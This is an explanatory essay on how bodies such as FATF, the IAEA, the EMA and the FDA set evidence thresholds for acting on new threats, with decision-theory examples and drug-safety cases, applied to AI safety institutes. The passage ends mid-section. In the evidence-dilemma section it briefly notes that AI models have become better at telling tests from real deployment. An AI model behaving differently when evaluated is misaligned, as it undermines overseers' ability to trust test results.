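# How Standard-Setting Bodies Decide When a New Technological Threat Warrants Action, and What Their Record Implies for AI Safety Institutes

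## What it means for a standard-setting body to act on a new threat

A standard-setting body issues rules or findings that governments, companies or professions expect one another to follow. Taken broadly, the term also covers drug regulators, which license particular products, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. When a new technology appears, or someone finds a harmful use for an old one, such a body has to decide whether the evidence of danger justifies action. The first reports are usually few and ambiguous. Responding to all of them will burden useful products needlessly, while waiting for proof will let some people come to harm. Governments have faced this problem for decades in medicine, nuclear energy and banking. Since 2023 several have also faced it in artificial intelligence and have set up AI safety institutes to test advanced models.

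### The bodies and their powers

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) writes the international rules against money laundering, terrorist financing and the financing of weapons of mass destruction. According to *The Financial Action Task Force (FATF)*, a page by Mongolia's financial intelligence unit, the G7 group of rich democracies set it up in 1989, and it now has 40 members and nine regional sister bodies. All the members meet at least three times a year in a Plenary, which decides by consensus. Under FATF's *Mandate of the Financial Action Task Force* (2019), members commit to implement its Recommendations and undergo peer reviews, which FATF publishes. The ministers who approved the mandate did not intend it to create legal rights or obligations. FATF's leverage comes from naming countries with weak controls, either on a "grey list" for closer monitoring or on a "black list" for the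 worst cases.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy and checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. States founded it by a treaty, its Statute, which opened for signature in October 1956. A Board of Governors from 35 countries takes the main decisions, nearly all by simple majority. The IAEA Statute entitles inspectors to "access at all times to all places and data" that fall under its safeguards, but those safeguards apply through agreements with the states concerned. The IAEA (2025) counted 191 states with such agreements in force in June 2025, 144 of which had also accepted an additional protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. When inspectors find a breach, the Board must call on the state to remedy it and must report it to the UN Security Council. The Board can also cut off the agency's assistance and ask the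 state to return supplied material, but it cannot impose sanctions or use force.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) has assessed medicines for the European Union since the EU set it up in 1995. Its committees of national experts weigh the evidence and make recommendations. For medicines with a single EU-wide licence, the European Commission then makes the decision that binds the manufacturer.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) both assesses the risks of drugs and decides what to do about them. The agency grew out of a law Congress passed in 1906. Its officials often consult outside advisers but are not bound by their votes. They can refuse to approve a drug, order a change to its label, or require the manufacturer to run safety studies after approval. They can also withdraw approval, though the manufacturer can ask for a hearing first.

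AI safety institutes are much younger than standard-setting bodies and mostly much weaker. The United Kingdom launched the first in November 2023, and the United States, Japan, Canada and Singapore soon followed. In 2025 the British institute became the AI Security Institute and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The institutes are part of government, and ministers decide what to do with their findings. *AI Safety Institutes*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site written soon after the May 2024 Seoul summit, lists three jobs for them: evaluating AI systems, supporting basic safety research, and passing information between governments, companies and scientists. Most of the institutes got access to companies' models through voluntary commitments, and the article warned that thorough testing might need deeper access than these offered.

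The European Union's AI Office is the exception because it does similar testing work but is also a regulator. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (The Next Web, August 2026) reported that the Commission can now evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

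### A ladder of action

Because these bodies have such different powers, "the body acted" can describe very different responses. The weakest is monitoring, in which a body collects reports and asks for more data. Stronger responses are, in order, issuing a warning, giving guidance, and making a binding rule. The strongest are suspending a product or activity and referring the matter to an authority with greater powers.

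| Body | A typical step | Place on the ladder | Who has to move next |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety institute | Tests a model and reports what it can do | Watching or warning | The developer, by choice |
| FATF | Publishes guidance on a new method of laundering money | Guidance | National governments |
| EMA | Recommends a new warning in a medicine's product information | Binding rule, once the licence changes | The manufacturer |
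| FDA | Withdraws a drug's approval | Suspension | The manufacturer, which must stop selling |
| IAEA | Reports a state to the Security Council | Referral | The Security Council |

Each body also has several possible responses. In EMA's *Signal management*, the mildest response to a possible new side effect is to ask the manufacturer for additional data in its next periodic safety report. The agency can also ask for a dedicated safety study. If the evidence calls for regulatory action, the options are a change to the product information, a "referral", or urgent safety restrictions. (In EU drug law, a referral is a formal review of a medicine by the EMA's own committees, which is quite different from a referral at the IAEA.) A body need not take every step in order, and urgent restrictions allow the EMA to skip some.

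Position on the ladder is a poor guide to practical effect. FATF has no legal force, yet its black list can all but cut a country off from foreign banks. FATF's *High-Risk Jurisdictions subject to a Call for Action* (2025) urges every jurisdiction to scrutinise business with listed countries more closely and, in the most serious cases, to apply countermeasures. FIN-FSA's *International cooperation* (2026) tells Finnish firms that the countermeasures against North Korea include ending correspondent relationships with its banks and closing those banks' branches abroad.

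Even the milder grey list can have effects that FATF does not ask for. Grey-listing does not require banks to apply extra checks, yet the Finnish supervisor had to remind them not to cut off whole classes of customers or disrupt humanitarian funds and remittances. A warning can therefore do as much damage as a ban if its audience overreacts, and any estimate of the harm from a mistaken warning has to include that damage.

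The IAEA offers the opposite case. On 12 June 2025 its Board found Iran in breach of its non-proliferation obligations, chiefly because Iran had failed to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. Reporting the breach to the Security Council required a second resolution, which the Board passed only on 9 September 2026, almost fifteen months later and after Israel and the United States had bombed Iran's nuclear facilities. Reporting Iran was the highest step open to the IAEA. The Council is nonetheless unlikely to take concrete action, because Russia and China hold vetoes (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*).

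That vote also shows how much depends on the decision rule. The September resolution passed by 23 votes to three, with eight abstentions, but under FATF's consensus rule the three objections would probably have stopped it. Two bodies with the same evidence, and members who judge it the same way, could take different levels of action only because one decides by vote and the other by consensus.

### Signals, thresholds and errors

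Most cases begin with a signal, which is information that suggests a new or changed risk and merits investigation but does not prove the risk exists. The term comes from drug safety, where signals are handled through a formal procedure. The European Medicines Agency's process has six steps: detection, validation, confirmation, prioritisation, assessment and recommendation. Manufacturers and national regulators look for signals alongside the agency. A single doctor's report or an unexpected pattern in a database can start the process.

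FATF instead works with threat typologies, which are patterns of misuse described from known cases so that others can learn to recognise them. One example is a particular way of passing criminal proceeds through shell companies. While a signal suggests that something may be wrong, a typology describes misuse already found in past cases and helps a bank or police force spot the next one. It gives little idea of how common the pattern is.

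The evidence threshold is the amount and kind of evidence that a body requires before it takes a given action. Each action has its own threshold. A few well-documented cases may be enough to justify requesting more data but far too few to justify withdrawing a drug that thousands of patients depend on. Where each threshold ought to lie depends on how much harm would come from acting needlessly and from failing to act when action was needed, and there is a formal theory of how to weigh the two.

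A body can go wrong in three ways. It raises a false alarm if it acts on a risk that later evidence shows was absent or much smaller than supposed. It misses a threat if the risk was real and it did nothing. The third error is delay, the time from the first credible report of a real risk to a given step on the ladder, so any figure for delay has to specify the step. Suppose doctors first report liver damage from a drug in 2010, and the regulator adds a warning in 2012 and withdraws the drug in 2017. The delay was two years to the warning, which the regulator's defenders will cite, and seven to the withdrawal, which its critics will cite.

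False alarms are the hardest of these to identify, because when no harm follows a warning, the warning may be the reason. For example, doctors may have stopped prescribing a drug to vulnerable patients, or banks may have closed a loophole before criminals used it at scale.

An example with invented numbers shows how much a warning weakens the evidence from a quiet period. Suppose a body thinks there is a 50% chance that a new threat is real. If the threat is real, the probability of serious harm within five years is 90% without a warning and 20% with one, because people take precautions. If it is not real, no harm appears either way. After five years without harm, the probability that the threat was real falls to about 9% if the body did not warn (0.05 divided by 0.55), but only to about 44% if it did (0.40 divided by 0.90). If the warning prevented all harm, the probability would stay at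 50%.

This argument is easy to abuse. A body that issues baseless warnings can claim credit for every disaster that does not happen, and the absence of disasters cannot refute the claim. Refuting it requires evidence about the risk itself, such as a trial that compares people who take a drug with people who do not, an inspection of a suspect site, or the experience of a country that ignored the warning and came to no harm. Without such evidence, a warning followed by no disaster should not be counted as either a success or a false alarm.

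AI already has open cases like this. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes several developers that released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because pre-release testing could not rule out that the models would help novices build biological weapons. The developers had not shown that this danger existed. If no novice ever builds such a weapon, the safeguards may have worked, they may have been unnecessary, or the practical difficulty of laboratory work may have prevented it regardless.

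### The evidence dilemma

Bengio led that assessment with an independent writing team, advised by a panel of nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. It covers research published before December 2025 and makes no policy recommendations. Its central idea for policymakers is the "evidence dilemma": AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers who act early may entrench ineffective or even harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm.

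The team attributes the dilemma to two causes. The first is limited scientific understanding. Researchers often cannot explain why a model produces a given output, tests before release do not reliably predict behaviour in use, and models have become better at telling a test from real deployment. The second is that developers know things outsiders do not, including what data they trained on, what safety problems arose during development and how the model performed in internal tests. Commercial competition and slow institutions make both problems worse. Capabilities improve from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years.

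The evidence is also stronger for some AI risks than for others. Bengio and colleagues consider it robust for harms from AI-generated media and for cybersecurity weaknesses, but for risks that depend on future capabilities it consists of modelling, laboratory studies and theoretical argument. A policymaker could therefore face a severe dilemma over one AI risk and hardly any over another.

The older bodies rarely face this dilemma as a single choice between acting too early and acting too late, because the ladder lets them take a small, reversible step on weak evidence while they look for better evidence. This helps only if the early step produces evidence, and the bodies differ more in their ability to obtain it than in their power to punish. The EMA and FDA can make a manufacturer run a study. IAEA inspectors have a legal right to inspect sites, although Murphy reported that Iran had not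 let them return to the bombed ones. FATF can draw on the case files of its member governments. An AI safety institute that depends on voluntary access may monitor a developer for a long time and learn only what the developer is willing to let it learn.

Evidence about a medicine also stays relevant longer than evidence about an AI model. A medicine stays the same molecule for as long as regulators study it, so each year of reports adds to the last. Developers replace AI models within months, and a careful finding about one model may be of little use in judging its successor. Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on how fast good evidence builds up and how long it stays relevant, and both vary more with the kind of evidence than with the institution that holds it. Case reports present much the same difficulties in any institution, and so do statistical alarms, whether they come from a database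 of side effects or the accounts of a uranium plant. The best way to study the record of these bodies is therefore by kind of evidence: case reports, typologies, statistical alarms, trials, inspections and forecasts.

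## How the cost of each kind of error sets a threshold

How sure a body should be before it acts depends on how bad a false alarm would be relative to a miss. Doctors have reasoned this way since the 1970s when deciding whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain, and regulators can use the same method with little change.

### The rule

Let *p* be the probability that the threat is real. Let *F* be the loss from a false alarm, meaning whatever the action destroys when there was no threat, such as the health of patients who go without a useful drug. Let *M* be the net loss from a miss, which is the harm the action would have prevented minus the loss the action itself would have caused. *M* excludes harm that would have happened even with the action, so it is small for an action that hardly works, however terrible the threat.

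A body that acts loses *F* if there is no threat, so its expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *F*. A body that does nothing loses *M* if the threat is real, so its expected loss is *p* × *M*. Acting is better when *p* × *M* exceeds (1 − *p*) × *F*, which rearranges to:

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 10%.

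*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the medical version as 1 / (1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and *H* is the net harm of treating someone who does not. Replacing *B* with *M* and *H* with *F* gives the same formula as before. The paper also adds a weight for the patient's values. Given the same medical facts, a patient who minds a serious bleed twice as much as a blood clot should require twice the probability of disease before taking a blood thinner as a patient who minds them equally.

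The rule is easier to apply when it separates new evidence from prior opinion. In terms of odds, a body should act when the odds that the threat is real exceed *F*/*M*. By Bayes's theorem, the odds after seeing some evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the threat is real than if it is not. So the body should act when:

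likelihood ratio > (*F* / *M*) × (prior odds against the threat)

Suppose a threat would do 100 units of harm if it were real and nobody responded. A warning costs 2 units and prevents 42 of the 100. A ban costs 50 units and prevents all 100. Before seeing any evidence, the body puts the probability that the threat is real at 1%, or odds of 99 to 1 against.

| Choice | *F* | *M* | Threshold | Likelihood ratio needed |
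|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn rather than do nothing | 2 | 40 | about 5% | 5 |
| Ban rather than do nothing | 50 | 50 | 50% | 99 |
| Ban rather than warn | 48 | 10 | about 83% | 475 |

Suppose new evidence is ten times as likely if the threat is real as if it is not. The odds that the threat is real rise to 10 to 99, a probability of about 9%. That is more than enough to justify the warning, where a miss is twenty times as bad as a false alarm, but far too low to justify the ban.

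The bottom row of the table matters for any body that can choose among several levels of action. Once a low-burden warning is available, a ban is justified only by the extra harm it would prevent, so its threshold rises from 50% to 83%. Critics often ask why a regulator that was worried enough to warn was not worried enough to ban. Sometimes the reason is that the warning was already preventing much of the harm.

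### Base rates

The 1% in that example is a base rate, and it affects the result more than most people expect. Suppose 1,000 signals reach a body and 10 of them are real. A test that catches 90% of the real signals and wrongly flags 5% of the rest will flag 9 real signals and about 50 false ones, so only about 15% of the flagged signals are real. Someone who hears that the test wrongly flags only 5% of harmless signals may well conclude that a flagged signal is 95% certain to be real.

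If 100 of the 1,000 signals were real, the same test would flag 90 real and 45 false, and two flagged signals in three would deserve the alarm. A body that looks for rare threats also gains much more from cutting false positives than from catching the last few real cases. With 10 real signals in 1,000, raising the test's sensitivity to 100% lifts the real share of flagged signals from 15% to only 17%, while cutting the false positive rate to 1% lifts it to 48%. (The alarm levels that drug regulators and nuclear inspectors use belong with the statistical evidence itself.)

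A second test helps greatly if its errors are independent of the first's. A signal that passed both would then have a 77% chance of being real. But two analyses of the same flawed database are not independent, so passing the second may add very little.

Testing again is another option, and it has its own cost. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) therefore uses two thresholds instead of one. A doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat at once above the upper one, and test in between. In the ban example, if we leave out the option of a warning and a study with the error rates above costs 1 unit, the study is worth running at any probability between about 7% and 89%. A body that puts the probability of the threat at 9% should order the study, even though 9% is far below the threshold for a ban.

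### The value of waiting

The reasoning so far applies to a body that decides only once. Often a body can decide again later with better information, and an action it cannot undo then has an extra cost, because it removes the chance to use that information. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) traces the idea to a 1974 essay by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher. They imagined a virgin redwood forest that its managers could either preserve or open to loggers. If the managers preserve it this year, they can still choose to log it next year, but if they log it, they can no longer choose to preserve it.

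The OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* calls this quasi-option value. It is the expected value of waiting minus the expected value of the better of the two immediate commitments. It exists only if the decision-maker is uncertain, at least one option is irreversible, and waiting will bring new information.

The ban shows how much difference this makes. Its cost of 50, spread evenly over ten years, is 5 a year, and the harm, spread the same way, is 10 a year. Suppose a study will settle the question within a year.

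- A permanent ban costs 50 whatever the study finds. Waiting costs nothing if the threat is unreal. If it is real, waiting costs 55: 10 in harm during the first year, then nine years of the ban. The permanent ban is better only if *p* exceeds 91%.
- A suspension that the body can lift costs 5 in the first year and prevents 10 units of harm if the threat is real. It is better than waiting if *p* exceeds 50%.

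The reversible action therefore needs much less evidence, and less still when the harm is irreversible. If half of the 100 units of harm would occur in the first year, the suspension prevents 50 units at a cost of 5, and its threshold drops to 10%. This assumes that the body would lift the suspension if the study found nothing. If no official would dare to end it, the suspension is in effect a permanent ban, and the body should hold it to the threshold for one.

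Acting and waiting often both have irreversible effects. Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for centuries, and nobody can recover the money spent on replacing power stations. Sunstein reports that Fisher himself thought theory alone could not settle whether irreversibility was a reason to cut emissions sooner or later. There is also little evidence on how large the value of waiting usually is. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which the value of waiting justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary disputes about what the forests were worth.

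Some information comes only from use, as when a rare side effect appears after a million people have taken a drug. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a regulator who learns both from the passage of time and from the spread of an irreversible technology, with an AI firm as the example. In the model, the policy with the best worst-case result is a cap on how fast the technology may grow, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in.

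### The precautionary principle and its critics

Environmental law addresses uncertain threats through the precautionary principle, which has no single agreed wording. The best-known version is Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration*, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in June 1992. For threats of "serious or irreversible damage", it forbids states to use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures. This rules out a threshold near 100% but leaves open how much lower it should be. Because the measures must be cost-effective, the cost of a false alarm still counts.

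The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) allows decision-makers to invoke the principle only after scientists have identified a possible danger and evaluated it as completely as they can, and only if there are "reasonable grounds for concern" but too little data to determine the risk. Any measure must be proportionate and consistent with similar measures. Decision-makers must compare the costs and benefits of acting with those of not acting, and review the measure as the science develops. They may decide to do nothing, or only to fund research. European law already requires companies to show that drugs and pesticides are safe before selling them, and the Commission regards this as one application of the principle, but not as a general rule.

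Some campaigners want that general rule. The Wingspread Declaration, produced by a meeting of environmentalists in 1998, puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that such strong versions lead "in no direction at all", because precautions carry risks too. Slow drug approval protects patients from bad drugs but deprives them of good ones. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal, and some substitutes for asbestos are themselves carcinogenic. A principle that forbids every step with a possible serious risk therefore forbids both regulating and not regulating. Sunstein argues that people overlook this because they notice the hazard in front of them and neglect the hazards that a precaution creates.

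In terms of the rule, the strong principle sets *F* to zero, and Sunstein is right that *F* is almost never zero. His objection does not apply to the milder versions; he calls the Rio wording sensible and the Commission's text "generally quite sensible". He wants them to match responses more closely to evidence, with weak evidence supporting more research, stronger evidence supporting public disclosure, and still stronger evidence supporting controls. That amounts to a separate threshold for each response.

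Defenders of precaution reply that the risks on each side of a decision need not be equal. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Wall Street Journal Editorial Revives the Sport of Precaution Bashing* compares drilling offshore oil wells with saving enough energy to make them unnecessary, and finds catastrophic risk in drilling and no appreciable risk in saving energy. This is a good reply where a cheap, safe alternative exists, but it does not help a drug regulator whose patients have no other treatment.

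Taleb (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, gives a different defence, which keeps the reversed burden of proof but applies it only where harm could spread through a whole system and end in irreversible ruin. For such threats *M* is so large that the threshold is close to zero. But almost any story can then meet it, so the argument becomes one about which threats qualify. Sunstein also uses genetically modified crops as an example, but to make the opposite point, that blocking cheaper and more nutritious food might itself cause many deaths.

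Sunstein's replacement for the strong principle draws on the economics of waiting. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) proposes that regulators facing an irreversible harm of unknown size should buy an "option", meaning they should pay now to keep the ability to prevent the harm later. This seems to me the most useful idea in the dispute, because it gives the regulator something definite to price.

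### Where the rule breaks down

The formula depends on estimates of the costs, and people can disagree widely about them. In Sunstein's figures for arsenic in American drinking water, a stricter limit would have cost more than $200 million a year, and estimates of the lives it would save ranged from five a year to more than a hundred. The cost per life saved was therefore between $2 million and $40 million. A twentyfold range in the ratio of *M* to *F* can move the threshold from 33%, if *M* is twice *F*, to about 2%, if it is forty times *F*. Even with perfect estimates, somebody must decide how to weigh a death against a lost benefit, which is why the European Commission calls the choice of response "eminently political".

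The probabilities may be harder to estimate, because a new threat has no base rate. The 1% in the example was invented. If the body had started from 0.1%, the same tenfold evidence would have raised the probability to only 1%, too low to justify even the warning.

Decision theorists have rules that need no probabilities, but the rules conflict. Maximin picks the action whose worst outcome is least bad. In the example, the worst outcome is a loss of 100 from doing nothing, 60 from warning and 50 from banning, so under this rule the body should ban. Minimax regret picks the action with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how much worse an action turns out than the best choice in hindsight. The largest regret is 50 for doing nothing, 50 for banning and 10 for warning, so under this rule the body should warn. Worst-case reasoning can also be unstable over time. *Dynamically Consistent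 Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) considers a decision-maker who consults several experts, judges each policy by its worst forecast, and picks the policy whose worst forecast is best. Such a person can make a choice today that they will regret tomorrow whatever they learn in between.

Both rules also leave out any danger that nobody has listed. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, suggest setting bounds on how good or bad an unforeseen outcome could be. Doing so at least makes the decision-maker state an assumption that would otherwise stay hidden.

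Finally, the people who decide may not bear the costs of their errors. A drug regulator is blamed when a drug it approved kills people, but much less when patients die waiting for a drug it held back. Suppose officials feel only a tenth of the cost of a mistaken ban. Their *F* falls from 50 to 5, and their threshold for a ban falls from 50% to 9%, so the evidence that justified only a warning would now be just enough for them to ban. The bias can also run the other way. Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, notes that politicians may delay without good reason when precautions cost money now and the benefits come in the distant future. Officials who feel only a tenth of the cost of a miss would not impose a ban until they were 91% sure.

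## Individual case reports in drug safety

A report that one patient took a medicine and then fell ill is the easiest evidence for a drug regulator to get, and usually the earliest. One report rarely shows that the medicine caused the illness, because people also fall ill for other reasons. Regulators have therefore had to work out how many reports, and of what quality, justify each increasingly strong action, and much of their current system grew out of one disaster.

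### Thalidomide

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide, a sedative, in October 1957. Doctors in dozens of countries prescribed it, often for nausea in pregnancy. Around 1960, German paediatricians began to see babies with shortened or missing arms and legs, a defect so rare that most of them had never seen a case. Two of them presented cases at a congress in 1960, but nobody connected the defect with a drug.

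Widukind Lenz, a Hamburg paediatrician, linked thalidomide to the birth defects by questioning the mothers. At first about one in five said they had taken the drug. When he asked about it by name, the figure rose to about half, since many had thought the pill too harmless to mention. Lenz telephoned the manufacturer, Grünenthal, on 15 November 1961. On 26 November a newspaper printed his suspicions, and the company withdrew the drug. In December the Australian obstetrician William McBride wrote in *The Lancet* that almost 20% of the babies he had delivered to women who took thalidomide had severe abnormalities, compared with a normal rate of 1.5%. By then the drug had harmed thousands of children, and the eventual total passed 10,000.

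Withdrawal came eleven days after Lenz's call and about four years after the launch. Countries with the same evidence also acted at different times. Canada stopped sales in March 1962, and Japan did not recall the drug until that September. Under the threshold rule, the decision was easy because other sedatives were available and the harm was severe and permanent. Even a 5% probability that Lenz was right would have justified withdrawal.

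Thalidomide was not on sale in the United States at the time because Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, had held up the application since September 1960. She found the safety data inadequate, and a British doctor's letter about nerve damage in four adult patients strengthened her doubts. Case reports of nerve damage thus helped to keep the drug off the US market before a much worse harm came to light. In 1962 Congress responded to the scandal by requiring companies to prove that their drugs work, and Britain set up a national scheme for reporting side effects in 1964.

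### Judging a single case

Assessors first check that the illness began a plausible time after the patient took the drug, which might be minutes for an allergic reaction and years for a cancer. They then ask whether the patient recovered after stopping the drug (a positive "dechallenge") and whether the illness returned when the patient resumed the drug (a positive "rechallenge"). They also look for other explanations, such as an infection, another medicine or the disease being treated.

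Some observations in a case report are much stronger evidence than others. Suppose half of all rashes that a drug did not cause clear up within a week. Recovery within a week of stopping the drug is then at most twice as likely if the drug caused the rash as if it did not. If an unrelated rash has a 2% chance of reappearing on the day the patient restarts the drug, a rash that returns that day can multiply the odds that the drug is the cause by as much as 50. Doctors seldom have evidence from restarting a drug, because they will not knowingly repeat one that may have destroyed a patient's liver. It mostly arises by accident, when a patient restarts a medicine before anyone suspects it.

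In 1981 Claudio Naranjo and colleagues in Toronto turned such questions into a scale with a maximum of 13 points, on which 9 or more means that the drug "definitely" caused the reaction. A birth defect does not go away when the mother stops taking the drug, or return when she resumes it. Without the points for those two signs, and for responses to a placebo or a changed dose, a case can score at most 8, so no single thalidomide birth could have rated higher than "probable". The missing evidence came from whole populations, as the number of affected births fell steeply about eight months after West Germany stopped selling the drug.

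Lenz's first round of questions showed that doctors' opinions are an unreliable guide to whether a drug caused harm. The European Medicines Agency's *Explanatory Note to GVP Module VII* (2026) therefore forbids companies to reject a case only because the person who reported it thought the drug was not responsible.

### From report to recommendation in the European Union

If a doctor in Portugal reports liver failure in a patient on a new cancer drug, the national regulator or manufacturer that receives the report must send it to EudraVigilance, the EU's database of suspected side effects, within 15 days because the reaction is serious. According to the European Medicines Agency's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026), the database received 1,765,581 reports in 2025 on about 1.13 million cases, since one case can generate several reports as new details arrive. Staff also checked more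 than 200,000 pairs of suspected duplicates, because a duplicate counts the same patient twice.

The next step is detection. Software summarises the reports for each substance every one, three or six months, and staff at the EMA or a national regulator check the summaries for new patterns. They do this partly with statistics that compare how often different drugs appear alongside a given illness. The EMA also keeps a list of serious conditions that medicines often cause, and staff examine reports of these whatever the statistics show, so a single report of liver failure may get a close look.

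The next step is validation, in which staff must decide whether the evidence for a possible new causal link justifies further analysis, under the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX* (2017). They count the cases that support a link through plausible timing, recovery after stopping the medicine, return of the effect on re-exposure and the absence of another likely cause. They also check whether the product information already mentions the effect, and how much it would matter to patients. In 2025 the EMA reviewed 1,201 potential signals for medicines with an EU-wide licence. It closed 894, kept monitoring 99 and was still reviewing 175 at the end of the year. The other 33, less than 3%, went to the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC), the EMA's safety committee.

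Before the committee takes up a signal, one of its members or a designated country has 30 days to confirm that it should. Confirmation does not mean that the drug caused the illness. The committee then sets a priority, taking account of how severe and reversible the harm is, how many people take the drug, and what would happen to patients who stopped taking it. European assessors therefore consider how a false alarm could harm patients before they have settled whether the risk is real.

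For a full assessment, the manufacturer normally has two months to submit its data and the committee has two more to assess it. A simple signal takes about five months from validation to recommendation, and longer if the committee asks for more data. A company that identifies an urgent safety issue must notify regulators within three working days, and regulators can then impose restrictions before the assessment is complete.

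PRAC handled 60 signals in 2025, including 27 that national regulators had validated. It recommended updating the product information for 26, including one about eyelash growth in patients taking the cancer drug afatinib. For 12 it required nothing beyond routine monitoring, and 21 were still open at the end of the year. The remaining one, about elderly people who needed hospital treatment after a live chikungunya vaccine, led to a referral. A potential signal on the EMA's list is thus unlikely to reach the committee, but about two thirds of the signals the committee settled led it to recommend a label change.

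These figures do not show how many of the 894 closed signals were real, because Module IX uses "refuted" for any signal for which assessors could not establish a causal link "at that point in time". Under the stricter 2026 note, companies are expected to show evidence against a causal link before they call a signal refuted. If the evidence is inconclusive, the signal stays open.

Additional searches of the same database have added little. From 2018, the EU required companies to search EudraVigilance for signals on selected drugs and notify regulators of what they found. Companies sent 61 notifications, of which 13 were valid and one reached the committee. The EU ended this duty in August 2025, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Questions and Answers on Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1466* (2026), though companies must still use the database in their own safety monitoring.

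### What persuades the committee

Insani, Pacurariu and colleagues (2018), in *Characteristics of drugs safety signals that predict safety related product information update*, examined which features of a signal lead to a label change. They started with the 300 signals that PRAC assessed between September 2012 and May 2016 and excluded 128, mostly because the committee had moved them into another procedure. They compared the 101 that led to an update with the 71 closed without action, then used a statistical model to estimate the effect of each promising feature while holding the others constant. An odds ratio of 4 means that the odds of an update were four times as high with the feature as without it.

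| Feature of the signal | Updated (of 101) | Closed (of 71) | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence from three or more types of source | 18 | 2 | 7.8 (1.5 to 40.1) |
| Serious event | 95 | 60 | 4.2 (1.3 to 13.9) |
| Plausible biological mechanism | 74 | 28 | 3.9 (1.9 to 8.0) |
| Drug no more than five years old | 16 | 5 | 3.9 (1.2 to 12.7) |
| Recovery on stopping, in at least one report | 36 | 23 | Left out of the model |
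| Return on re-exposure, in at least one report | 34 | 18 | Left out of the model |

Recovery after stopping a drug and recurrence after taking it again, the classic signs of causation, made no clear difference. These signs could still be useful, since staff had already considered them at validation and the signals that reached the committee may have differed little on these points. A signal also counted as having one of these signs if a single report showed it, and one good report among fifty poor ones is weak evidence.

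The largest effect is based on only 20 signals, so its interval is wide. Cause and effect could also be partly reversed, since assessors who already take a signal seriously may search harder for other kinds of evidence. The study measures the committee's decisions, and an update does not prove that the risk was real. Still, 43% of the updates were based on case reports alone, so the committee does act without a trial or a population study.

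Mechanism is a riskier criterion. The committee rejected a suspected link between two arthritis drugs and brain tumours partly because the drugs' molecules are too large to pass easily from the blood into the brain, which is a reasonable argument. But scientists did not identify the protein through which thalidomide damages embryos until 2010, so anyone who had insisted on a known mechanism in 1961 would have left the drug on sale.

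### A lower standard for warnings than for benefits

American regulations require a manufacturer to warn of a clinically significant hazard once there is "reasonable evidence" of a causal association with the drug. For the separate list of adverse reactions, "some basis to believe" in a link is enough, as FDA (2008) noted in a rule on label changes. In Europe, a warning may require less evidence than a listing. Insani and colleagues found that an effect's return when patients took the drug again was associated with listing it as a side effect, while seriousness was associated with adding a warning. They suggest that the committee will warn of a life-threatening event on limited evidence. However, only 13 of their signals led to a warning alone.

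"Reasonable evidence" has no numerical threshold, and Singh and Loke (2012) call it open to interpretation in *Drug safety assessment in clinical trials*. They also report that about two thirds of the FDA's major safety actions in 2009, including withdrawals and boxed warnings, its most prominent type, relied on case reports.

Claims of benefit face a much higher standard, "substantial evidence" from adequate and well-controlled studies. For decades the FDA normally expected two such trials, although since 1997 Congress had allowed it to accept one with supporting evidence. Prasad and Makary (2026), then senior FDA officials, made one trial the default in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*. A company still needs a controlled trial to claim a benefit, while the FDA can require a warning without one.

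There are good reasons to require less evidence of harm than of benefit. Doctors can still prescribe a drug after a mistaken warning, whereas a mistaken finding of benefit exposes every patient who takes it to side effects for nothing. Rare harms are also nearly impossible to prove in trials. If none of 3,000 patients in a trial suffers a particular harm, its true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000. It would also be unethical to test a drug suspected of causing birth defects on pregnant women. Finally, manufacturers gain from proving that a drug works and will pay for trials, but nobody has a comparable incentive to prove that it causes harm.

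Some critics want the standard to be lower still. The 2008 rule lets a company add a warning before the FDA approves the change, but only if it has enough evidence of a causal link. Public Citizen, a consumer group, objected to the proposal, arguing that the test for when a company *must* warn need not be the test for when it *may*. The usual reply is that weak warnings crowd out important ones. A label with fifty warnings does protect patients poorly, but Public Citizen's distinction is sound because the first test guards against missing warnings and the second against poorly supported ones.

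### The 2021 vaccine pause

On 13 April 2021 the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, recommended that clinics stop giving Johnson & Johnson's Covid-19 vaccine. Six women aged 18 to 48 had developed clots in the veins that drain the brain and low platelet counts 6 to 13 days after vaccination, and one had died. Clinics had given more than 6.8 million doses by then.

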